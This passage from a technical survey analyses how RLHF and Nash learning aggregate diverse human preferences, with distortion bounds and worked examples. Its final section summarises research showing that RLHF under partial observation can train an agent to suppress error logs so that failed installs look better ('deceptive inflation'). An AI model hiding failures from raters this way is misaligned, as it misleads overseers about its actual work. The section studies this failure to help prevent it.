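The bound compares the slope of $\sigma$ at zero with its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. The curve is steep near zero and flattens further out, so an extra unit of utility changes the win rate a lot when a preference is mild but very little when it is strong. If $\sigma$ were a straight line, win rates would depend only on the difference in average utility, and comparisons would reveal the answer that is best on average. $\sigma$ is nearly straight over this range when $\beta$ is small, so in this respect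 it helps if people choose less reliably, although a developer then needs more comparisons to measure the win rates.

A ratio can make a small loss look large. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the utilities of all answers approach zero, and so does the difference between them. For $\beta=5$, the largest absolute loss in this family of examples is about 0.21, at $\varepsilon\approx0.35$, where a has utility 0.42 and the other answers have utility 0.20. The ratio there is only about 2, but users lose far more than they do when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero.

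### Several comparisons per person

Asking each person for a second comparison can reveal the hidden minority. Suppose each user compares one answer with two others, and the two choices are independent given that user's utilities. An ordinary answer beats two other ordinary answers 25% of the time. Answer a beats two of them 31% of the time, because nearly everyone in the minority picks it twice. With 500 users for each answer, that difference is about three standard errors, so answer a would usually stand out.

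Seeing this requires keeping track of who made each comparison. Standard reward fitting pools all the comparisons and loses the pattern.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that many voting rules cannot exploit it. If the majority's utility for the other answers rises very slightly, $a$ loses narrowly to each of them, which makes it a Condorcet loser. Many rules give a Condorcet loser at most a $1/m$ chance of winning, which is usually considered a virtue. All of these rules, including those behind RLHF and Nash learning, have the same lower bound on distortion, however many comparisons each person makes. To choose $a$ because a minority strongly prefers it, a method would have to override the majority in every direct contest.

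Halpern and colleagues survey more positive results. In models where utility is linear in known features, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the distribution of preferences, under mild conditions on its structure. A developer could then maximise average utility, or an egalitarian alternative that gives more weight to the worst off. One comparison per person can't support the egalitarian choice, because a win rate of one half could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal camps disagree strongly. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also identify the distribution, and the time they take to choose may partly indicate how strong their preferences are.

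Even when the distribution can be identified in principle, a realistic dataset may not be enough to estimate it well. In a simulation by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, each simulated user compared five pairs. An algorithm then sorted the users into groups and fitted a separate reward to each group. With two groups, the estimate of average utility was better than standard RLHF's, but with three or five it got worse. The researchers suggest that each group may have had too little data, or that the algorithm may have settled on a poor solution.

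The people who make repeated comparisons also may not be representative of users. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors each made many comparisons, but even a perfect model of how their preferences differed would provide little evidence of how preferences vary among millions of users.

### Asking how much better an answer is

A more direct approach is to ask people how much they prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that binary choices can be insufficient even with only one person to satisfy. Suppose one model fixes a dangerous error on a medical prompt, and another slightly improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, though the first is much more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only binary choices can always pick the best available model, because those choices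 don't measure how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another.

In theory, Bradley-Terry choices show how strongly people prefer one response to another, since larger gaps in utility produce higher win rates. Whitfill and Slocum object that correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice could both win nearly 100% of the time.

They therefore asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The reward model learns to predict these amounts, by minimising

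$$\sum_i\big(r(y_i')-r(y_i)-w_i\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the amount for moving from $y_i$ to $y_i'$. If the amounts measure utility accurately and the data cover every prompt and pair of answers, maximising the fitted reward gives the best available model.

Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each pair took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary choices. This suggests the amounts are not just noise, but the first model had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of number it had to predict. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on chatbot benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

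The amounts also did not follow a logistic distribution, which they take as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. This evidence is weaker, because the model assumes logistic noise in judgements of a given pair and makes no assumption about how utility gaps vary from one pair to another.

Money makes it easy to express how strongly someone prefers an answer, but it doesn't settle how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A dollar matters less to a rich person, so the rich would tend to offer more for the same improvement. The labelers also didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. A price reflects what a labeler believes an answer is worth, so a labeler who doesn't notice the medical error will put no value on correcting it.

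Whitfill and Slocum put labelers on a common scale by dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This suits their purpose, which is to serve the preferences of a single developer. For a population, it can remove the differences in how strongly people feel, which the ratings were meant to capture. In the example with the hidden minority, the minority would state amounts ten times as large as the majority's. Division would make the two groups' amounts the same size, and answer a would look like the worst answer instead of the best, because four fifths of users prefer the others. If the same people also judged many other prompts, their overall standard deviations might be similar, and the division would do less harm.

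### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias instead propose a sign estimator, which needs no new kind of data. It assumes that people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric. If one group's preference for X over Y is 0.3 stronger than average, there must be an equally large group whose preference is 0.3 weaker.

Under this assumption, the majority in any direct comparison prefers the answer with the higher average utility. To see why, let $t$ be $\beta$ times the difference in average utility between two answers, and let $e$ be $\beta$ times a person's deviation from that difference. The win rate is

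$$g(t)=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(t+e)\big].$$

Since $e$ and $-e$ are equally likely and $\sigma(-e)=1-\sigma(e)$, we have $g(0)=\tfrac12$. And $g$ increases with $t$, so the win rate is above one half exactly when the first answer has the higher average.

The conflicting-instructions example satisfies the assumption, because the two groups are equally large and differ from the average by the same amount in opposite directions. The full answer beats the cautious one 52% of the time and does have the higher average. The usual fit ranks them the wrong way round because it tries to match the size of every win rate. The sign estimator instead looks for the reward function whose ordering agrees with as many of the observed choices as possible:

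$$\max_r\;\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big(r(w_i)-r(l_i)\big),$$

where $w_i$ and $l_i$ are again the winner and loser of comparison $i$. With unlimited data, this recovers the correct order of average utilities.

An order alone isn't enough to predict how training with a KL penalty will behave, because the exponential tilt also depends on the size of the reward gaps. But when utilities are linear in known features, the estimator recovers the direction of the average weight vector, and therefore the relative sizes of all the gaps. The overall scale remains unknown, but adjusting the penalty weight can compensate for it.

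The estimator's angular error shrinks roughly as $M^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. That is slower than the usual $M^{-1/2}$ rate, but much faster than the rates of general methods for estimating a mixed population, which get slower as the number of features grows. Finding the exact maximum is also computationally hard, because a tiny change in $r$ usually changes no signs, so the gradient is usually zero. In practice, Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

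They tested the method on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini received a summary of a real person's survey answers and estimated, for 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, how likely that person would be to prefer one to the other. The researchers fitted a linear utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and cut the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%. It also did better than the algorithm that sorted users into groups, even though it ignored who had made each comparison.

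The researchers did not make the simulated preferences symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But one language model simulated all 200 people, and pairs of them differed by only about 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer an answer. Real users may disagree more, and their disagreements may be less symmetric.

The symmetry assumption rules out the case where comparisons mislead most, in which a small group with strong feelings faces a large group with mild ones. In the opening example, the majority's gap is 0.3 above the average and the minority's is 0.9 below it, so the sign estimator would choose X, as RLHF does. A developer with only one comparison per person also can't check the assumption. It would imply that all the answers were equally good if applied to the population with the hidden minority.

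## How much average utility do RLHF and Nash learning lose?

When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.53 at $\beta=5$, as the example with the hidden minority showed. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed, reaches that limit. It works directly with the win rates $p(x\succ y)$ instead of fitting a reward.

Nash learning works like a game between two policies. Each answers the same prompt, and a random user picks the answer they prefer. Training looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. Without a KL limit, if one answer beats every other, the policy always gives that one. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all equally often, the policy gives each a third of the time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

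In the previous section's example with conflicting instructions, the full answer beats both of the others, so Nash learning picks it and users get an average utility of 0.50. RLHF picks the cautious answer, which gives them 0.45. But Nash learning can also pick an answer with lower average utility. When three quarters of users mildly prefer X and the rest strongly prefer Y, X wins 55% of comparisons and both methods choose it, even though Y would have given users 1.22 times as much utility on average.

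### An upper bound for Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues bound the loss by trapping the logistic curve between straight lines. Write $\bar u(x)$ for the average utility of answer $x$, and let

$$\ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

be the average slope of $\sigma$ between 0 and $\beta$. The slope at zero is $\frac14$, and $\ell$ is never larger than that. Their linearisation lemma states that

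$$p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\Big(\tfrac14\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\Big).$$

To prove the lemma, suppose one user values $x$ at $u$ and $y$ at $v$. If $u\ge v$, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so this user's win rate minus one half is at most $\frac{\beta}{4}(u-v)$. If $u<v$, the curve lies below the straight line from $-\beta$ to 0, so the same difference is at most $\beta\ell(u-v)$. Because utilities are never negative and $\ell\le\frac14$, both bounds are at most $\beta(\frac14u-\ell v)$. Averaging over users gives the lemma.

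The guarantee for Nash learning then takes two lines. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi^*$ the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The game treats both players alike, so $\hat\pi$ wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including $\pi^*$. Therefore

$$0\;\le\;\beta\Big(\tfrac14\,\bar u(\hat\pi)-\ell\,\bar u(\pi^*)\Big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\bar u(\pi^*)}{\bar u(\hat\pi)}\;\le\;\kappa=\frac{1}{4\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

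This is exactly the lower bound from the previous section.

The proof works for any closed set of allowed policies that contains every mixture of its members, including the set defined by a $\chi^2$ budget. But the guarantee is relative to the best policy within the budget, so it is worth little if the budget is too tight to allow a good policy.

With a KL penalty instead of a budget, the guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies whose KL divergence is no larger than its own. This makes the guarantee weaker than it may seem. Gölz and colleagues point out that a method that always returned the reference policy would do perfectly by this standard, because the reference policy has zero KL divergence and would be compared only with itself.

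### RLHF uses the inequality twice

Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda score, as the previous section explained. Call this answer $\hat x$ and the best answer $x^*$, and let $\bar u(D)$ be the average utility of the answers that people draw for comparison. Applying the lemma to both answers' Borda scores, and using $B(\hat x)\ge B(x^*)$, gives

$$\ell\,\bar u(x^*)\;\le\;\tfrac14\,\bar u(\hat x)+\big(\tfrac14-\ell\big)\,\bar u(D).$$

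Borda scores average one half, so the winner's score is at least one half. The lemma then also gives $\bar u(D)\le\kappa\,\bar u(\hat x)$. Substituting this leaves

$$\frac{\bar u(x^*)}{\bar u(\hat x)}\;\le\;\kappa^2.$$

Nash learning compares its policy directly with the best one. RLHF compares its answer and the best answer separately with the typical answer in the data, and each comparison can distort the result. If the winner is at least as good as the average answer in the data, the same steps give the smaller bound $2\kappa-1$, which is 4.07 at $\beta=5$.

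Gölz and colleagues also construct populations on which the Borda rule does badly, which gives a lower bound for RLHF's worst case.

| $\beta$ | Nash learning, worst case | RLHF without a KL limit, at least | RLHF without a KL limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large $\beta$, the lower bound for RLHF approaches $\beta$, twice the value for Nash learning. Nobody has closed the gap between the last two columns. DPO has the same solution as RLHF in this setting, so the bounds also apply to it.

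In a version of their construction with $\beta=5$, about 4.8% of users value answers A, B and C at 0.58, 1 and 0. Another 3.8% value them at 1, 0 and 0.02. Everyone else values A and B at 0 and C at just over 0.02. A and B then tie, A beats C 51.8% of the time, and C beats B very slightly more than half the time. If almost all comparisons involve B, the fitted reward ranks C first, because C does slightly better against B than A does. Yet A's average utility is about 3.5 times C's. Nash learning never gives C, because A beats it.

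### A KL budget can make RLHF much worse

All of this assumes no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. With a KL budget, the policy may be unable to reach the best answer, and the outcome of RLHF then depends on how it ranks the remaining answers. Here is an example with $\beta=5$, adapted from one by Gölz and colleagues.

| Group | Share of users | Answer P | Answer Q | Answer R |
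|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

R is by far the best answer, and a policy without a KL limit would learn to give it. Suppose R also makes up 99% of the answers in the preference data, with P and Q at 0.5% each. The rewards for P and Q then depend almost entirely on comparisons with R. Q beats R 3.6% of the time and P only 3.2%, because the minority strongly prefer Q to R. So Q gets a slightly higher reward than P, although P beats Q in 71% of direct comparisons and is more than six times as good on average.

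Now suppose the reference policy gives P and Q about half the time each and R almost never. A KL budget of $\log 2$ is enough to always give P or to always give Q, but giving R frequently requires a much larger budget. How much users lose depends on how rare R is.

| Probability of R under the reference policy | RLHF's average utility | Best average utility within the budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
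| $10^{-6}$ | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.26 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| $10^{-141}$ | 0.03 | 0.19 | 6.1 |

When R has a probability of one in a million, RLHF uses most of its budget to make R more common, which helps users. The small error in ranking P and Q decides the outcome only when R is far rarer than that. Nash learning would choose P in that case, because P beats Q and no allowed policy can produce R often enough to matter.

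The ratio can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In the original example, the majority value P at $1/\beta$ and the minority make up about $10e^{-\beta}$ of users. At large $\beta$, the majority almost never choose P or Q over R, so the win rates of P and Q against R are of order $e^{-\beta}$, and a minority of that size is enough to put Q ahead. Because so few users value Q, P's average utility is $e^\beta/(10\beta)$ times Q's, which is about 3 at $\beta=5$, 220 at $\beta=10$ and 22,000 at $\beta=15$.

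### How much of the loss comes from mismatched data?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution of answers in the preference data and the reference policy, and isn't a basic property of RLHF. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that these two distributions give an answer. (This $B$ is unrelated to the Borda score.) For RLHF with clipped rewards, they prove that the distortion is of order $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of KL penalties. When the two distributions are identical, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

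In the example with P, Q and R, the log-ratio for R is about 14, 46 and 325 nats in the three rows of the table. The loss grows with the log-ratio but stays far below $\beta B$.

Clipping replaces any reward beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. The example suggests why this can help. The fitted rewards of P and Q are 3.36 and 3.31 below R's. If the developer set the lower limit at 3 below R's reward, P and Q would both be raised to that limit and tie, and the policy would keep giving each about half the time. In the last row of the table, this would cut the ratio from 6.1 to about 1.7.

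The results of the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Gölz and colleagues say that their exponential lower bound relies on a large difference between the data and the reference policy, and they leave open the case where the two match. Their proof gives R a reference probability below $e^{-2e^{\beta}}$, so $B$ is exponential in $\beta$ and a loss of order $\beta B$ is consistent with their result. In both papers, some loss of order $\beta$ is also unavoidable in the worst case.

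The remaining dispute is mostly about which case a developer should expect. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users disagree. Gölz and colleagues emphasise that Nash learning does not need the mismatch to stay below that extreme. Also, "optimal" here means optimal only up to a constant factor, which can make a large difference to users. At $\beta=10$, distortions of 5 and 10 are both of order $\beta$, but users get half as much utility in the second case.

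Comparison data match the reference policy if the developer samples the answers from that policy, but not if the developer reuses comparisons between other models' answers. The mismatch can be larger than the per-token differences suggest, because small differences add up over a long answer. If one model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability 10% higher than another model does, the log-ratio for the whole answer is about 48 nats. This is a worst case over answers, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

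### When people compare neighbours

So far, each comparison has involved two independent draws from the same distribution. If the choice of one answer affects which answer it is compared with, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any $\beta$, even when the KL budget isn't binding. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of answers in which each is narrowly preferred to the previous one but has lower average utility. With three equally large groups of users and $\beta=5$, the chain starts like this:

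| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

At each step, the group that liked the previous answer most loses all its utility, and the other two groups gain a little. Those two groups prefer the change, but their total gain is smaller than the first group's loss. As the chain gets longer, average utility falls towards zero.

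If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, a Bradley-Terry fit can match each neighbouring win rate almost exactly, so the fitted reward rises at every step. RLHF then picks the last answer, which is close to worthless. Comparing answers further apart would reveal the problem, since the first answer beats the fourth 56% of the time. Nash learning uses the win rate of every pair, however rarely people compare the two answers, and its bound still holds.

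Gölz and colleagues see the same risk in chatbot leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices, so its top model corresponds to the answer that RLHF would pick. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so a model's opponents aren't a random sample. The proof shows that such sampling can produce a misleading ranking, but it gives no evidence that any published ranking is wrong.

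### How many users does Nash learning need?

The bounds above assume that the developer knows every win rate exactly. If each estimated win rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the Nash-learning proof still works, and average utility falls by at most a further $4\varepsilon/\beta$. But it is difficult to make $\varepsilon$ small for every pair.

Suppose $n$ users each make $d$ comparisons among $m$ answers, and the rarest answer has probability $q$ in each draw. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves an expected average utility of at least

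$$\frac1\kappa\,\bar u(\pi^*)-O\!\left(\frac1\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(mn)}{n\,\min\{1,\,dq^2\}}}+\frac{\log(mn)}{n\,\beta\,q^2}\right).$$

For large $n$ the square root dominates, so the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. With one comparison per user, the error is also proportional to $1/q$, because a pair of rare answers comes up with a probability of order $q^2$. If the rarest answer is half as common, the same accuracy therefore takes about four times as many users. More comparisons per user help only until $d$ reaches $1/q^2$, because beyond that the error comes from having too few users.

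Suppose there are 100 equally common answers, $\beta=5$, and each user makes one comparison. If the hidden constant were 1, reducing the square-root term to 0.05 would take about 3 million users. With 1,000 answers, it would take about 430 million. The main term of the corresponding bound for RLHF without a KL limit depends on $n$ and $q$ in the same way.

Mismatched data therefore affect Nash learning too, but they increase the number of comparisons it needs instead of causing a lasting bias. In the example with P, Q and R, only one comparison in 20,000 is between P and Q. Establishing that P beats Q by a margin of three standard errors takes about 45 such comparisons, and so about 900,000 comparisons in all.

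A language model's long answers almost never recur, so nobody can estimate their win rates one pair at a time. A network has to predict the win rates of pairs it has never seen, and it may get some of them systematically wrong. Gölz and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by analysing a single prompt and assuming that the developer can learn people's preferences on it. Their theorem therefore limits the harm from disagreement between people, but not the additional harm from bad generalisation.

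### Representing people in proportion

A policy can have high average utility and still leave some people with nothing. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population, and they mention proportional fairness as one possible extension. Population-proportional alignment aims to give each answer in proportion to the share of users who would choose it, so an answer that a quarter of users would choose is given a quarter of the time.

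In the example where three quarters of users mildly prefer X and the rest strongly prefer Y, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X (RLHF and Nash learning) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| X 75% of the time, Y 25% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Always Y (highest average) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.55 |

The proportional policy gives the minority something at little cost to the majority. It also avoids having to compare different people's utilities.

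But counting only people's favourite answers ignores good compromises. Suppose there are 100 equally large groups. Each values its own favourite answer at 1 and the other groups' favourites at 0, and everyone values a compromise answer at 0.9. A proportional policy gives each favourite 1% of the time, so the average utility is 0.01. RLHF and Nash learning both pick the compromise, because 99 of the 100 groups prefer it to any given favourite. Proportional alignment can therefore have a far worse distortion than either of them, since it isn't designed to achieve a high average.

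Pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people like each answer best either. Suppose that in one population, half of the users rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. In another, all six possible orders are equally common. If people always choose according to their ranking, every win rate is one half in both populations. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second. The share of people whose favourite is a given answer can't exceed that answer's lowest win rate, but this limit is one half for all three answers in both populations.

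### Different answers for different groups

The trade-off between majority and minority arises because everyone gets the same distribution of answers. Suppose there are two equally common types of user and two possible answers. One type values the first answer at 1 and the second at 0, and the other type has the opposite preferences. Any policy that treats both types the same has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that adapts to each user's type can reach 1. Many chatbots have some information about their users, from custom instructions, settings or memory of earlier conversations.

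*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses such information to extend the Nash-learning guarantee to many groups at once. The developer names the groups in advance. Running Nash learning separately on each group would work only if the groups didn't overlap, because a user might be over 60, a parent and an expert, and can receive only one answer. Treating every combination as its own group would split the data too finely, since 20 groups can form about a million combinations.

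Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) keeps a separate distribution of answers and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, the method mixes the distributions of all the user's groups. The user makes one comparison, and each of their groups then shifts its distribution towards answers that seem to win against the mixture. A group also gains weight if its distribution is doing better than the mixture. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training.

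Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the largest margin, in wins minus losses, by which any fixed allowed policy could beat the trained one within group $k$. If $T$ users take part and a share $p_k$ of the population belongs to the group, Brodkey and colleagues prove that with high probability, for all groups at once,

$$\varepsilon_k\;\le\;8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T\,p_k}}+\frac{8RH}{T\,p_k}.$$

$H$ is the KL budget plus terms that grow only logarithmically with the number of groups. If the method draws pairs of answers at random, $R$ is the number of possible pairs, $m(m-1)/2$. $R$ drops to $m-1$ if one answer in each pair comes from the current policy, because the comparisons then focus on answers the policy might give.

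For example, suppose there are 10 answers, 20 groups that each include at least 10% of users, a KL budget of 0.5 and 95% confidence. Guaranteeing a margin of at most 0.1 in every group requires about 7 million users if the current policy helps to choose the pairs, and about 37 million if the pairs are random. With 2,000 groups, each still including at least 10% of users, these numbers would rise by only about 75%.

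The margin and the linearisation lemma together imply that each group's average utility is at least $1/\kappa$ times the best average that any fixed allowed policy could give that group, minus $2\varepsilon_k/\beta$. So every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The factor $1/\kappa$ can't be improved in general, because the information about users may be irrelevant to what they want.

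The guarantee is much better when a group's members largely agree. Brodkey and colleagues apply the lemma to each person's shortfall from their favourite answer instead of to their utility. Suppose people's favourite answers would give an average utility of 0.95, and the best fixed policy gives 0.90. At $\beta=5$ and with plenty of data, average utility is at least 0.82, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.36. The argument works for any policy that no allowed policy beats, so ordinary Nash learning also loses little when people mostly agree.

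### A test with coffee

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on data from a public coffee tasting in which people rated four coffees. They set some people aside for choosing groups, which left 3,369, and treated the ratings as true utilities. For each person, the learner saw one simulated comparison and which of six overlapping groups the person belonged to, such as parents or people who work from home. Using people held out from training, the researchers divided the average utility each group would get from its best fixed policy by the average utility the group actually received.

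| Method | Ratio in the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| No training, every coffee equally likely | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average utility over the whole population but left several groups worse off than if everyone had received a random coffee. Its guarantee covers only the population average, so this result is consistent with it. GLHF had the lowest ratio in every group, but in the worst-off group it did only slightly better than no training.

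In this experiment, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. This corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, which makes $\kappa$ infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. At $\beta=4$, where the theory does apply, the ratios were similar: 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the role of sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-group ratio was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the untrained baseline, which chose answers at random. The baseline did poorly partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

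The researchers describe both studies as exploratory. They picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and chose to include groups whose tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that can tell groups apart. Neither study trained a language model. With only four coffees or six answers, one comparison per person is enough to estimate every win rate well, but it would not be enough for the many answers a chatbot might give.

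## What if the people giving the comparisons are mistaken or influenced?

The coffee experiment treated people's ratings as their true utilities, which is reasonable for the taste of coffee. But people often can't tell how good medical advice or a long program is when they rate it. Let $u(y)$ be how good answer $y$ really is for someone, and $\tilde u(y)$ how good it seems to them when they compare it with another answer. As the first section explained, even unlimited comparisons can reveal only $\tilde u$, so they can't reveal the bias, $b(y)=\tilde u(y)-u(y)$.

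Agreement doesn't expose the bias either, because people may all miss the same error. Suppose a hesitant but correct diagnosis is worth 0.8 and people value it correctly, while a confident wrong one is worth 0.3 but seems worth 0.9 to everyone. With $\beta=5$, the wrong diagnosis wins 62% of comparisons, however many people judge. Carelessness does much less harm. If people valued both diagnoses correctly but chose at random a fifth of the time, the correct one would still win 84% of comparisons.

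### Values and errors can produce the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who sees only a person's behaviour can't separate that person's values from their errors, however long the observer watches. They describe a person by a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases.

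Suppose a student asks a chatbot to review an essay, and always prefers a review that praises the essay to one that lists its faults. This preference has at least four possible explanations.

| What the student values | How the student chooses | What a chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Picks the review they value most | Praise |
| Criticism | Picks the review they value least | Criticise |
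| Neither | Picks praise out of habit | Either |
| A better essay | Judges sensibly, except that praise sways them | Criticise |

Watching the student in more situations doesn't help. For any behaviour, even one observed completely, and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

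Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. But some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. In one, the person maximises reward perfectly, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else.

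Simplicity isn't even enough to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program. The sensible explanation in the table's last row is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly praise and every other bias affect the student. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. Their results require a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

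RLHF avoids the problem by assuming a planner. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that, more often than not, people choose the answer they value more, which rules out the student who picks what they value least. It also assumes that praise doesn't affect anyone's judgement, so using it always leads to the explanation in the first row.

A more modest assumption can be enough to correct for a bias. Suppose a warm tone adds nothing to a review's value but makes every review look better by the same amount. We can then show people the same criticisms in a warm and a neutral tone. If they prefer the warm version 73% of the time, tone adds 1 to the log-odds, and we can subtract 1 from the fitted reward of every warm review. The comparisons measure the size of the effect but can't establish that it is a bias, since a student who gives up when criticised coldly might reasonably say that a warm tone does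 make a review more valuable.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. They hope a small set of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A chatbot that uses tools does much of its work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF learns when people judge such work from an incomplete record. Let $s$ be the full history of what happened, $G(s)$ its true value, or return, and $O(s)$ the part that the rater sees. The rater considers which histories could have produced that record and gives each a probability $B(s'\mid O(s))$. They compare records by their expected return. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF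 then learns

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s'),$$

which is how good the history looks. Training maximises the average of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, and DPO has the same problem.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can go on to install the CUDA package. Success adds 10 to the return and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and we can assume that a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than a visible one. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The table shows average returns in two situations.

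| Policy | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true | Apparent | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true | Apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows no result. At 50%, such a log seems worth −2 to the rater, halfway between 1 for stopping early and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding failures looks better, and RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Visible failures look better only if suspicion exceeds five sixths.

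In the second situation, the rater is suspicious enough to take a silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. CUDA is so unlikely to install that the agent should stop after the driver, but stopping also leaves a silent log. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to try installing CUDA, which will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's return, counting zero when they don't, and let $E^-$ be the same for underestimates. Then a policy's average apparent return is

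$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-.$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its $E^+$ and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ are both higher than the best policy's, and overjustification if its $E^-$ and true return $J$ are both lower. Neither definition requires intent on the model's part.

They prove that if each history always produces the same record, and RLHF ranks a policy that isn't truly optimal above one that is, the higher-ranked policy must show at least one of these failures. It has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the optimal policy, so its $E^+$ must be higher or its $E^-$ lower.

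In this model, the rater's beliefs stay fixed while training changes the policy. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy would judge its average return correctly. For example, if an agent always tried to install CUDA and always hid its failures, such a rater would know that a silent log meant failure, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding it.

### When the true return can still be recovered

If a developer knows exactly what raters believe when they see each record, the developer can fit a reward that accounts for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true return, up to a constant, unless some change to the step-by-step rewards would alter the return of at least one history but not the expected return of any record.

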